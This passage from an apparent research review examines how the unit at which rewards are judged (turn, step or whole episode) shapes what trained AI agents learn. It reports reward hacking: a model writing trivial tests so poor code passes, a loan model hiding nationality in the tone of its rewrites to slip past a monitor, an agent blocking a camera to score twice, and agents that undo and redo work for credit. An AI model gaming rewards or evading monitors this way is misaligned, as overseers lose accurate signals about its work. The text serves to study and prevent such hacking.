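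The risk of the assistant influencing the user is harder to reduce, because a longer conversation gives it more time to do so before the user judges it. Liang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding an outcome that the assistant's claims could not alter. A rating given after a month of conversations would cover a longer period, but if the assistant had flattered the user throughout, the flattery could have influenced the rating.

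## Turns and whole tasks in AI agents

An agent that repairs software or searches the web may take dozens of turns before anyone can check the result. Each turn consists of an action and the environment's response. A developer who judges only the finished task gets a reliable signal but learns little about any one turn.

Scoring turns can help in two ways. The developer can keep success at the whole task as the goal and use turn scores only to improve credit assignment. This helps the agent learn faster without changing which behaviour training would favour with unlimited data. Or the developer can change the objective by rewarding something else, such as an overseer's opinion of each turn, which can change the favoured behaviour even with unlimited data.

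### Sharing one result among many turns

GRPO gives every turn in a run the same credit, based on how much better the run's outcome was than the average for that task. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split this credit into three parts. Write R for the run's outcome, μ for the average outcome, V for the chance of success at the start of a turn, and Q for the chance of success once the agent has acted. Then

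R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

Only Q − V measures the turn itself. V − μ depends on how well the earlier turns went, and R − Q depends on luck and later mistakes.

As a constructed example, suppose an agent fixes the date bug in half of its runs. In one run it starts by editing the wrong file, so by the third turn its chance of success is only 20%. It then notices the mistake and opens the right file, which raises the chance to 40%, but the run fails anyway. The credit for the third turn is

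0 − 0.5 = (0 − 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.2) + (0.2 − 0.5)

The turn improved the agent's chances by 0.2 and receives −0.5, so this update makes a good action less likely.

Averaging over many runs corrects much of this problem. Suppose the agent opens the right file half of the time here, and otherwise carries on in the wrong file and always fails. Opening the right file then gets an average credit of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while carrying on gets −0.5. Training discourages both actions, but it discourages carrying on more. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, opening the right file becomes more likely. Equal sharing therefore mostly makes learning slow and noisy, but doesn't change its goal. Averaging helps little, however, in a long task with only a few runs.

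RTPO instead saves a copy of the environment at the start of a turn, makes several attempts from there, and compares each attempt's outcome with their average. Because the attempts share a starting point, this comparison removes the part of the credit that depends on earlier turns. Training works backwards from the last turn, so each attempt continues with a policy already trained on the later turns. Saving a copy is feasible for a software project but not for a conversation with a real customer.

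With the open model Qwen3-8B, RTPO averaged 61.7 points on eight tests of mathematics and question answering, compared with 53.7 for GRPO. Some of this gain may not come from how RTPO assigns credit, because RTPO also ensures that the agent trains on the same text it saw when it acted. Li and colleagues removed that difference in a separate comparison on four mathematics tests. RTPO averaged 79.1%, and three other methods that credit turns or branches averaged 74.7% to 78.2%. RTPO's lead of 0.9 points over the best of these methods is weak evidence for its particular way of assigning credit.

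### Combining turn and episode credit

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, a method that needs no extra attempts. It groups turns from different runs of a task when the agent saw the same observation, then compares what followed. These comparisons are more local than comparisons of whole runs, but the groups can be small. The same observation can also follow different histories; for example, a file looks the same whether or not the agent has just run the tests.

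GACA therefore mixes the two kinds of credit:

credit = (1 − λ) × episode credit + λ × turn credit

The weight λ is larger when the agent's response was improbable under its own policy, relative to its other responses in that run. An average response gets a weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising gets 1. The idea is that surprising responses tend to occur where the agent has real alternatives, which is where local credit is most useful. To check this, the researchers took 32 pairs of turns and sampled new responses at each turn. Two responses sampled at the same turn led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turns and 10.4% at the others.

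Experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared several mixtures on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text.

| Credit used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.9% |
| Turn only | 84.6% |
| Half of each, the best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| Mixture set by surprise | 96.9% |
| The same surprise scores, shuffled among turns | 88.5% |

Both kinds of credit come from the same task outcomes, but either one alone did much worse than a simple mixture. The shuffled scores also did worse than a fixed mixture, so estimating badly which turns matter can be worse than not estimating it at all. The exact margins are less certain because GACA's 96.9% comes from one training run, at the checkpoint that did best on these same evaluations.

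A method that redistributes an outcome can still change the objective by accident. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) multiplies each turn's outcome credit by a positive number within fixed limits. The number depends on how a hint about how to do the task changes the probability of the agent's action. If the hint makes the action more likely, the turn tends to get more credit when the run succeeds and less blame when it fails. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 89.1% of the time with this method and 81.2% with GRPO. Its success rate also fell more slowly as tasks got longer, by 0.54 percentage points per extra turn compared with 2.91 for GRPO, although those slopes are based on only six types of task.

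The multiplier never turns credit into blame within a run. But it can do so on average, as a constructed example shows. An agent chooses equally often between action A, which leads to success 40% of the time, and action B, which leads to success 60% of the time. A success earns 0.5 and a failure −0.5, so A averages −0.1 and B averages +0.1. Now suppose the hint is misleading and favours A. The method multiplies A's credit by 1.5 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, and does the reverse for B. The averages become

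A: 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15

B: 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15

Training now favours the action that fails more often. The ALFWorld results suggest the hints there were good enough to prevent this, but keeping the sign of every update does not guarantee that training will avoid it.

### Rewarding progress

Developers can also estimate a run's chance of success after every turn and reward the change in that estimate. In a constructed example, the estimated chance of fixing the date bug starts at 0.2. The agent writes a correct fix, then deletes and restores it twice, so the estimate moves to 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The rewards are +0.4, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3. They add up to 0.4, the same total the agent would have received by stopping after the first fix.

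If the developer rewards only the increases, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration, the same run earns 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0. The agent earns another 0.3 each time it deletes and restores its own fix, so an agent that maximises the total would keep doing this.

Even when the changes cancel, their total depends on the last estimate, so a run whose estimate rose from 0.2 to 0.6 before it failed still earns 0.4. To divide up the actual result, the developer has to add a final change from the last estimate, here 0.6, to the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Every run's total is then its outcome minus the starting estimate of 0.2, so the runs rank the same as they would by outcome alone. This is potential-based reward shaping, with the estimate as the potential.

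Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reward progress in agents that answer hard questions by searching documents. A frozen copy of the starting model measures how predictable the correct answer is from the transcript so far. Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A turn earns

log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

Halving the gap therefore earns a reward of 0.69, however large the gap was at the start. In one run, after several fruitless turns, the agent reworded its query and found the answer, a software company's former name. That turn earned 5.44.

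TRACE's paper considers several versions of the turn reward, and they don't all cancel.

| Turn reward | Depends only on the start and end? |
|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | Yes |
| Change divided by the remaining gap | No |
| Logarithm of the ratio of gaps | Yes |
| Log ratio averaged over up to three turns, with extra outcome credit near the end | No |

Dividing by the remaining gap makes the total depend on how many turns the agent uses. In a made-up example, an agent that closes the gap from 4 to 1 in one turn earns 3/4 = 0.75, while an agent that goes from 4 to 2 and then from 2 to 1 earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The log ratio gives a total of 1.39 in both cases.

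The reported runs use the averaged version, in which each turn's credit combines its own change with those of the next two turns, with relative weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This makes sense because a search may only list a page, and the answer appears when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the changes no longer cancel exactly. In the date-bug example, averaging makes the total 0.41 instead of 0.40. The total is also 0.41 with only one round trip, so repeating it still doesn't earn more credit, and the turns that delete the fix still get negative credit.

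However, timing affects the total. If the estimate rises by 0.4 once in a five-turn run, the credits add up to 0.16 if the rise comes on the first turn and 0.68 if it comes on the last. TRACE applies each credit to its own turn and doesn't train the agent to maximise this sum, which limits the incentive to delay progress. The last three turns also get extra credit for the final outcome. Splitting one of these turns in two would have a small zoning effect, because it would change which turns get the extra credit.

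On four tests of long searches, TRACE raised the average score from 29.5 with GRPO to 34.0 for a small Qwen3 model, and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a larger one. The researchers also trained the small model with each turn reward and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, one of the four. It scored 30.0 with GRPO, 32.4 with the change in log-probability, 34.6 with the change divided by the gap, and 35.5 with the log ratio. Turn rewards probably help, but these are single runs, and the change divided by the gap, which doesn't cancel, scored within a point of the log ratio, whose one-step changes do. The outcome also had most of the weight in training. When the researchers raised the weight on turn rewards to the highest value they tried, the score fell to 31.1.

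TRACE needs a short, known answer. Many different patches could fix the date bug, so the probability of one of them would be a poor measure of progress towards the others. Tao and colleagues suggest using signals from running the code instead.

### Telling the agent which step it is on

An agent can have trouble learning from a reward for the current step if its input doesn't identify that step. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward and the step information separately in simulated robot tasks. A vision-language model divides each task into steps, such as grasping an object and then moving it, and writes a reward function for each. The stepwise reward counts only progress on the current step and adds a bonus when the step is complete. The alternative rewards progress on all the steps at once. The researchers trained policies with each reward, both with and without the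 number of the current step as an input.

| Reward | Policy knows the step | Policy doesn't know the step |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| All steps at once | 42.8% | 40.2% |

The stepwise reward raised average success by 25 percentage points when the policy was given the step number and by 7 when it was not. Providing the step number added 21 points with the stepwise reward but only 3 with the other reward. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining the two. Without the step number, the same scene can receive different rewards, and nothing in the policy's input explains the difference. Memory states solve this problem for history-dependent rewards.

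The averages don't show how results varied across the three groups of tasks. On one of them, Meta-World, a policy that wasn't given the current step did worse with the stepwise reward (46.4%) than with all the rewards at once (53.0%). The all-at-once reward also lacked the completion bonus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of focusing on one step.

Step-by-step rewards also require a check that each step is finished. Zhang and colleagues deliberately added errors to this check to measure their effect. Success fell from 94.0% to 21.8% when the checker accepted 30% of unfinished steps, but only to 66.0% when it rejected 30% of finished ones. The checker can re-check a step it wrongly rejected, but once it wrongly accepts one, the robot has already received the bonus and the reward has moved on to a step the robot isn't ready for.

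The step number only goes up during training, but the researchers let it go down in later tests, where a robot had to recover after they disturbed its work. With the corrected step number, the robot completed 76.0% of these tasks, compared with 1.5% when the number stayed the same. A developer training this ability would have to be careful with the bonus. If the robot received it again each time it repeated a step, it could increase its reward by dropping the object and picking it up, much like the agent that deletes and restores its fix.

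### Approving each step in advance

The methods above are all meant to make the agent better at the whole task. *MONA* instead changes the objective, training each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful at the time. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward by combining steps that would not have earned it separately, such as weakening the tests for the date bug and later passing them.

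The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten test cases for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. It gets one reward for valid and correct tests and another for code that passes them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA on the same two rewards earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

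In the loan setting, the model rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to accept it from the rewrite alone. In the constructed dataset, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For one applicant whose expenses nearly equalled their income, the rewrite was reassuring when the application listed them as Welsh and doubtful when it listed them as English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality and were about as accurate as possible without it.

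The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's saved results. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

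That success relied on an exact approval function. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task.

The source of the approval also matters. In the loan setting, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The hacking returned because the agent learned to signal the nationality to the copy. *MONA* therefore recommends that overseers judge in advance whether a plan looks good, without seeing its outcome.

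Feedback on outcomes is safer when the agent cannot tamper with them. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, feedback after the purchase produced a more honest assistant, which seems to contradict the loan result. But the shopping assistant could not alter the outcome, whereas the loan decision depended on text the agent had written.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to appreciate it. The paper's example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks from their hidden strategies were still limited. It presented the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

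MONA also does not address cheating within a single step, such as code that recognises the expected test cases and returns the stored answers. Its protection therefore depends on where steps begin and end. If a developer merged writing the tests and writing the code into one step, training would optimise both rewards together and again favour simple tests. The paper recommends using the largest steps that an overseer can evaluate accurately.

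In the programming experiment, MONA succeeded without a better reward. Writing simple tests and then poor code still earned the higher total reward, and the agent avoided this only because training never added the rewards for the two steps together. So even if rewards rank policies identically at every unit, a developer could still get different behaviour by changing the span over which training optimises reward.

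## When rewards learned at different units can agree

In the cases so far, changing the unit changed at least one of four things: the information the judge or the model had, the standard the judge applied, the rule for combining scores, or the span over which training optimised the policy. The table gives a clear example from each case and two from the work on agents.

| Case | What differed | Did the best behaviour change? |
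|---|---|---|
| Checks with a delayed benefit | Information: short units cut the benefit off from its cause | Yes, from never checking to always checking |
| Robot clips, with a judge who averages | Combining scores: longer clips gave smaller step rewards | Yes, once the developer added an energy penalty |
| Delivery game | Judge's standard: rewards in the clip, or quality of decisions | No, if the learned scores are exact |
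| Repeated bets | Judge's standard: each loss felt separately, or wins and losses netted | Yes, from declining to accepting |
| Mathematical solutions | Combining scores: sum or minimum | Yes, from talking about problems to solving them |
| Shopping advice | Information: feedback before or after the outcome | Yes, from false claims to more honest advice |
| Writing tests, then code | Optimised span: each step, or both together | Yes, from useful tests to overly simple ones |
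| One outcome divided among many turns | Only the division of credit | No, though learning speed did |

The rows on checks, robot clips and bets come from constructed examples. The rows on mathematics, shopping and tests describe what trained systems did. This is indirect evidence about the optimum, because training may not reach it.

The best behaviour stayed the same in the delivery game and when methods divided one outcome among turns. In both cases, the step scores for a run added up to the value of the whole run, apart from a constant that was the same for every policy. This suggests that agreement between rewards learned at different units requires step scores to add up in this way.

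### Four conditions

With enough varied data, reward models learned at different units will rank policies the same way if:

1. the value of two joined segments is the value of the earlier one plus the value of the later one, given everything that came before it;
2. the model sees everything the judgement depends on;
3. fitting and policy training combine scores by the same rule;
4. developers set constants and discounting per unit of time, not per item judged.

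These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. To see why additivity matters, write V(s | h) for the value that a judge gives segment s when it follows history h, and write hs for the history followed by the segment. Leaving discounting aside for now, additivity means that for any two consecutive segments s and t,

V(st | h) = V(s | h) + V(t | hs)

It follows that every way of cutting up a run gives the same total. The proof is by induction on the number of segments. With one segment, the total is the value of the run. If every division into k segments gives that value, then so does every division into k + 1, because joining the last two segments produces a division into k segments and, by additivity, leaves the total unchanged.

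The proof holds for segments of any length, with boundaries anywhere, so it rules out both scale effects and zoning effects in the totals. A policy's expected total is the average total across its runs, so the ranking of policies also stays the same.

Additivity depends on the judge scoring each stretch given everything that came before, by reporting how much it changes the score of the episode so far. Additivity fails if the judge scores each stretch in isolation, as in the peak-end example with discomfort ratings.

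This works for a wide range of judges. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a judge whose rankings of histories, and of lotteries over histories, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Such a judge has a utility u(h) for every history h, and the reward for a new step can be the change in u. These rewards add up to the total change in u over the history, even if the judge follows the peak-end rule.

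The drawback is that the reward can depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues point out that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A judge may also struggle to say how much one step in the middle of a long run added to the whole.

Taking the minimum, like adding, can give a run the same score whatever the unit. If the score of each segment is the score of its worst step, the lowest segment score is the score of the worst step in the run, wherever the boundaries fall. The same proof works with "minimum" in place of "sum". In the section on mathematics, the minimum changed because the judge gave a merged step 0.5 for being half right, instead of the score of its worst part.

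### Letting the model see the past

The example with delayed checks satisfies additivity, because the label of a unit is the sum of its step labels. The learned reward still changed sign because the model lacked some of the information that determined the labels.

Write X for the number of checks in a unit of L steps, and P for the number of checks made one step before each of those steps. Adding up the step labels gives

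Y = −X + 2P

exactly, for every unit. The two counts share L − 1 of their L steps, so a model that sees only X attributes part of the effect of P to X, and more of it as the units grow. That is why the weight changed sign. If the model sees both counts, it has nothing to misattribute, and it learns the true weights of −1 and 2 from units of any length.

The data must also make it possible to estimate a separate weight for each count. Suppose again that the agent can add checks only on odd-numbered steps, and that two-step units start on odd steps. Every unit that contains a check then also contains its benefit, so X and P are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. In a six-step task, all of these weights correctly rank always checking above never checking. But in a five-step task, the final check has a cost and no benefit, and a model with weights of 0.5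 and 0.5 would still score adding it above skipping it. Units that start on even steps would reveal the mistake.

### Combining scores the same way

When Yin and colleagues fitted a reward model to average passage scores and then trained a policy on sums, the length of the best reply depended on a constant that the preferences could not determine. A developer can avoid part of this problem by weighting each unit's average by the unit's length. For example, if a three-step unit averages 0.5 per step and a two-step unit averages 1, the five steps total 3.5 and average 0.7. The unweighted average of the two unit scores is 0.75, and moving the boundary between the units could change it.

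Geographers found that only the overall mean is unaffected by rezoning, and a similar result holds here. For runs of equal length, a policy's total reward is its mean reward per step times a fixed number. If each unit's label is the sum of its step labels, a developer who judged many runs of two policies and compared their totals would rank the policies the same way whichever unit was judged. The choice of unit can matter when the developer uses a model to work out which features produced those totals, because the model's weights resemble regression slopes more than means, and rezoning can change slopes.

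A constant added to each item's score must also scale with the item's length if the totals are to agree. Adding 0.2 per item adds 1 to a run divided into five steps but only 0.4 to the same run divided into two stretches. Adding 0.2 for each step within an item adds 1 to the run either way. A constant per item also led Cheng and colleagues' model to put a whole solution into one step.

### Discounting by the unit

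It is easy to keep the common default discount factor of 0.99 when changing the unit. With 0.99 per step, the agent looks ahead roughly 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. With 0.99 per ten-step unit, it looks ahead roughly 100 units, or about 1,000 steps.

Applying the same discount factor per unit instead of per step can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after 200 steps. If the discount applies per step, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40, so the agent takes the immediate reward. If it applies per ten-step unit, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 2.45, so the agent waits. To keep the original preference, the developer should discount each ten-step unit by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and also discount the rewards within each unit per step.

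For units of varying length, each unit needs its own discount. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows for this, because it lets the discount factor depend on the step. If step 1 has reward r₁ and discount γ₁, and step 2 has r₂ and γ₂, then the two steps joined together have

reward = r₁ + γ₁r₂, discount = γ₁γ₂

and everything that follows keeps its value. A reward that lacks this adjustment can give an agent a reason to merge steps, since a distant reward counts for more when fewer steps precede it.

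The simulated judge's error rate can also depend on the discount factor. Assmus and colleagues note that with a discount factor of 0.99, raising the average reward by 1 per step raises the return by about 100. They multiplied the differences in return by 0.1 before putting them into the logistic formula. For one robot they used a discount factor of 0.999, where the same improvement raises the return by about 1,000, so they multiplied by 0.01 instead. Otherwise the judge would have become more reliable just because they had changed the discount factor.

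### Why potential shaping survives a change of unit

Over a unit of n steps, potential shaping adds only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential, because the terms in between cancel. Shaping would add the same amount if the unit were a single step with discount γⁿ. So we get the same reward whether we shape before or after grouping steps into units.

In the earlier example of the robot and the door, shaping changed the step rewards from 0, 0 and 10 to 4, 4 and 2. Joining the first two steps gives 8 and 2, which still add up to 10. The total can change, however, if a developer rewards only increases in the estimated chance of fixing the date bug. The agent that twice deletes and restores its fix then earns 1.0 when the developer scores every turn, but 0.4 when each deletion and the restoration that follows count as one unit, because each pair produces no net increase.

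*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that if a goal-seeking agent's preferences satisfy strong enough conditions, its entire utility is a difference in potential. Only the start and end of a run would then count, so a developer could divide the run at any point without changing its total reward. Those conditions would be too strong for the date bug if the developer also cared how the agent fixed it.

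### The same target at different costs

Even if every unit leads to the same reward, some units can take far longer to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode of H steps into m equal segments and gives the agent one signal per segment. The signal is either the sum of the segment's rewards, plus noise, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, where the probability of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of that sum. The goal is always to maximize expected total reward, and performance is measured by how much return the agent loses while learning, compared with an optimal policy.

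When the agent sees sums, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments provide more observations, but each observation covers less of the episode, and these two effects cancel out. With thumbs, the upper bound on the loss contains the factor

e^(H·r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward a step can have. In the paper's experiments, H was 100 and r_max was 0.5. The factor is then 1.3 for single-step segments, 3.5 for five-step segments, and about 70 billion for one segment that covers the whole episode. These are factors in a worst-case guarantee, not measured losses. But Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid roughly this exponential growth in the worst case. In their experiments, the loss also grew explosively as they reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1.

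This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat when the sum is large. Suppose good steps are worth 0.5 and slightly worse ones 0.4. Judged one at a time, they get a thumbs-up 62% and 60% of the time. In segments of 20 steps of the same kind, they get one 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so the ratings hardly distinguish them. Comparing the two segments directly would help. Their totals differ by 2, so the judge would choose the better one 88% of the time. The exponential penalty is therefore a reason to avoid absolute ratings of long runs, but it applies less strongly to comparisons between runs of similar quality.

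Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results to tasks with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also let the algorithm choose the segment boundaries after seeing each run. Equal segments gave the best guarantee, and adapting the boundaries to what happened in the run made little difference. But they assume the judge applies the same formula to any segment, whereas people may well judge a segment more accurately if it ends at a natural break.

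Both papers infer the underlying rewards from the ratings and then maximise those rewards. Earlier work instead trained the policy to maximise the probability of a positive rating. Liu and colleagues object that this can make the best policy depend on the history and be hard to compute. A constructed example shows that maximising this probability can also bring back the dependence on the evaluation unit.

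Suppose a safe policy earns 0.2 on each of ten steps. A risky policy earns either 1 on every step or −0.5 on every step, with equal probability. The expected total is 2 for the safe policy and 2.5 for the risky one.

| What training maximises | Safe policy | Risky policy | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 2 | 2.5 | Risky |
| Expected thumbs-up, one rating per run | 0.88 | 0.50 | Safe |
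| Expected thumbs-up, one rating per step | 5.50 | 5.54 | Risky |

The judge's underlying rewards are the same throughout. A developer who maximises inferred reward gets the risky policy whichever unit the judge rates. If the developer maximises ratings instead, the policy depends on the unit.

### Segments that include an estimate of the future

Assmus and colleagues show another way that different units can agree, using a method with no reward model. Their method uses the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises expected return fastest. They prove that the gradient for the full task equals the gradient for segments of length L, divided by 1 − γ^L. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the segment gradient by about 20 for five-step segments and about 2.5 for fifty-step segments. The multiplier is always positive, so both gradients point in the same direction.

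The theorem holds under three assumptions. The judge's score for a segment's last step must include the expected reward from continuing with the current policy. The segments must come from that same policy. Their starting points must be sampled according to the discount, so later parts of a run appear less often. Under these assumptions, each action has the same long-run value in a segment as in the full task, and each state has the same weight as in the full task.

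Segment values of this kind are not additive, because each one already includes future rewards and summing them would count later rewards more than once. Assmus and colleagues avoid this by treating segments as samples for estimating the gradient. The result applies only to the current policy, so the method needs new judgements as training changes the policy.

They also fine-tuned a language model to write less toxic text, using a classifier to judge toxicity. Their method compared sentences, and P3O, another method, compared whole continuations of a prompt. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, the two achieved very similar trade-offs between reducing toxicity and staying close to the original model. With longer continuations, the sentence method reduced toxicity faster and P3O more slowly, but the trade-offs stayed similar. We would expect this if the two units set the same target but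 differed in how quickly a model learns from them. Toxicity is a favourable case for agreement, though, because a classifier can usually recognise a toxic sentence without seeing what follows.

### Learning step rewards from whole runs

Lightman and colleagues found that step labels taught a reward model faster than verdicts on whole solutions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how large this advantage has to be. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each run and looks for step rewards that add up to those totals. They prove that the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

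H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

apart from a logarithmic factor, where H is the length of a run and n is the number of runs. C measures coverage. For each state and action, divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios.

The result is surprising because errors in step rewards can cancel within a run. A model might overrate one step and underrate another, fit every total in the data, and then give too much reward to a new policy that takes only the overrated step. The proof uses the fact that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If many runs pass through the same state, different beginnings combine with different endings, and the model's errors can't cancel in all of those combinations.

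For example, suppose a task has ten steps with two actions available at each, and the data came from random choices. A new policy that always takes the same action at each step takes its chosen actions twice as often as they appear in the data, so C = 2. But it also produces the same run every time, and that run makes up only about one in 1,024 runs in the data. Earlier analyses often depended on this ratio of 1,024, which doubles with every extra step.

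The guarantee requires that the totals are sums of fixed step rewards and that the model can represent those rewards. It applies only to a fixed set of data, not to data collected while the policy changes. A bound that is polynomial in the horizon can still require much more data as runs get longer. If runs become ten times as long, this bound requires a thousand times as many of them to ensure the same accuracy. When the data are comparisons instead of numerical totals, the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards.

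In chat assistants and reasoning models, the state is usually the entire text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states and actions is then essentially as hard as covering whole runs. In the ten-step example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024. Their theorem is therefore less reassuring about language models than the paper's title might suggest, and it doesn't contradict the advantage that Lightman and colleagues measured.

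### Advantages add up, but success estimates do not

Some developers score a step by estimating how well a run will go after it. Jia and colleagues show that the details matter. Take any reference policy μ. Its Q-value for a step is the expected return from taking that step and then following μ. Its advantage is that Q-value minus the expected return from following μ all along. If training uses the advantage as the reward, the expected total for any policy π is

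J(π) − J(μ)

where J is the true expected return. The second term is the same for every π, so the advantage ranks all policies correctly, even if μ is a poor policy. With Q-values as the reward, training can favour the wrong policy.

The counterexample has two steps, which we can think of as a software repair. The agent either reads the code first or starts patching immediately. If it reads first, it can then write a good fix worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. If it starts patching immediately, it can finish with a patch worth 2/3 or 1/2. The reference policy reads the code but always writes the bad fix.

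| Behaviour | True value | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, then write the good fix | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Patch immediately, then finish well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-value of patching immediately already includes the 1/2 that the reference policy would go on to earn, and the next step then counts the final patch again. Training on Q-values therefore favours patching immediately and loses 1/3. Advantages subtract what the agent could already expect, so they don't count anything twice. A developer who estimates the chance of success after each turn therefore has a strong reason to reward changes in the estimate instead of its level.

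### Judgements that no step reward can reproduce

All of these agreement results assume that a suitable reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no reward based only on the current state and action can express some tasks. One of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The agent should do equally well by always going north, south, east or west, and worse by changing direction. But if north and east are both best actions in every square, an agent that alternates between them earns as much as one that always goes north.

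*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be the optimal set only if it consists of every policy that picks from a list of best actions in each state. This rules out consistency standards, which are common in practice. Suppose a software project accepts either tabs or spaces for indentation, but not a mixture. A reward model that scores whole files can easily enforce this, but one that receives a single line at a time can't unless its input also includes the style the file has used so far.

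Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from it by a single action, then searches for a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above these alternatives. They tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Random sets are probably stranger than the tasks developers care about, so we can't infer from this how common the problem is. The algorithm also needs a complete model of a finite environment, which nobody has for a chat assistant.

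Bowling and colleagues give an exact condition for when a reward can depend on the latest step alone. Adding a step t before a history h must change its utility by a fixed amount and a fixed factor:

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Rewards learned at different units can agree only if an earlier step never reverses the judge's preference between two continuations. A rule that indentation be consistent violates this condition, because a tab is better after a tab and a space is better after a space. Risk aversion can violate it too. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it cares enough about a steady total, it should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. Adding the earlier result to the state solves the problem.

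Giving a reward model memory of a run doesn't help when the developer's preference depends on several runs together. Suppose a developer wants the fastest agent that causes at most 0.5 units of harm per run on average. Slow runs cause no harm and fast runs cause 1 unit. The developer prefers an agent that is always slow to one that is always fast, because the fast agent causes too much harm. Now suppose each agent does half of its runs slowly and the rest as before. The first agent is still always slow, but the second now causes an acceptable 0.5 units of harm on average and is faster than the first, so the developer prefers it. No score for single runs can reproduce both preferences, even if the reward model sees the whole run. The developer's verdict on a fast run depends on the agent's other runs, so the natural unit to evaluate here is the policy.

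### Choosing a unit can mean choosing a standard

When the four conditions hold, the unit affects only how efficiently a model learns, so it is reasonable to treat it as a technical setting and pick whichever unit teaches the model fastest. When they fail, the choice of unit should also take into account why they fail.

If a judge of short units was missing information, we can say which judgement is better without taking a position on values. The shopper who learns that the television doesn't have 8K resolution knows more than the shopper who has just finished chatting. But someone who dislikes each lost bet and someone who cares only about the final balance could have the same information, and we can't use a theorem about rewards to decide which of them an agent should follow.

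Abel and colleagues separate deciding what the task is from finding a reward that conveys it. A developer who starts by choosing a convenient unit can end up deciding both at once. It seems better to decide first what should count, such as whether losses matter when they happen, and then find a unit at which judges can apply that standard reliably. Lee and colleagues similarly advise political scientists to let a theory determine the size of their zones.

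The date bug involves both kinds of disagreement. More context should correct a judge who approves the cosmetic edit. But whether the agent's clumsy search should count against it depends on the user's priorities. Someone who pays for every minute of computing may care about the search, while someone who leaves the agent running overnight may not. A developer who judges only finished repairs has decided that the search doesn't matter.

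## How to test whether a reward model depends on its unit

A developer can test for dependence on the unit by keeping the behaviour fixed and changing only the units in which people judge it. The tools for this already exist, but researchers built most of them for other purposes and have tried only parts of the procedure. For an agent whose runs last about twenty steps, a full test could have four stages:

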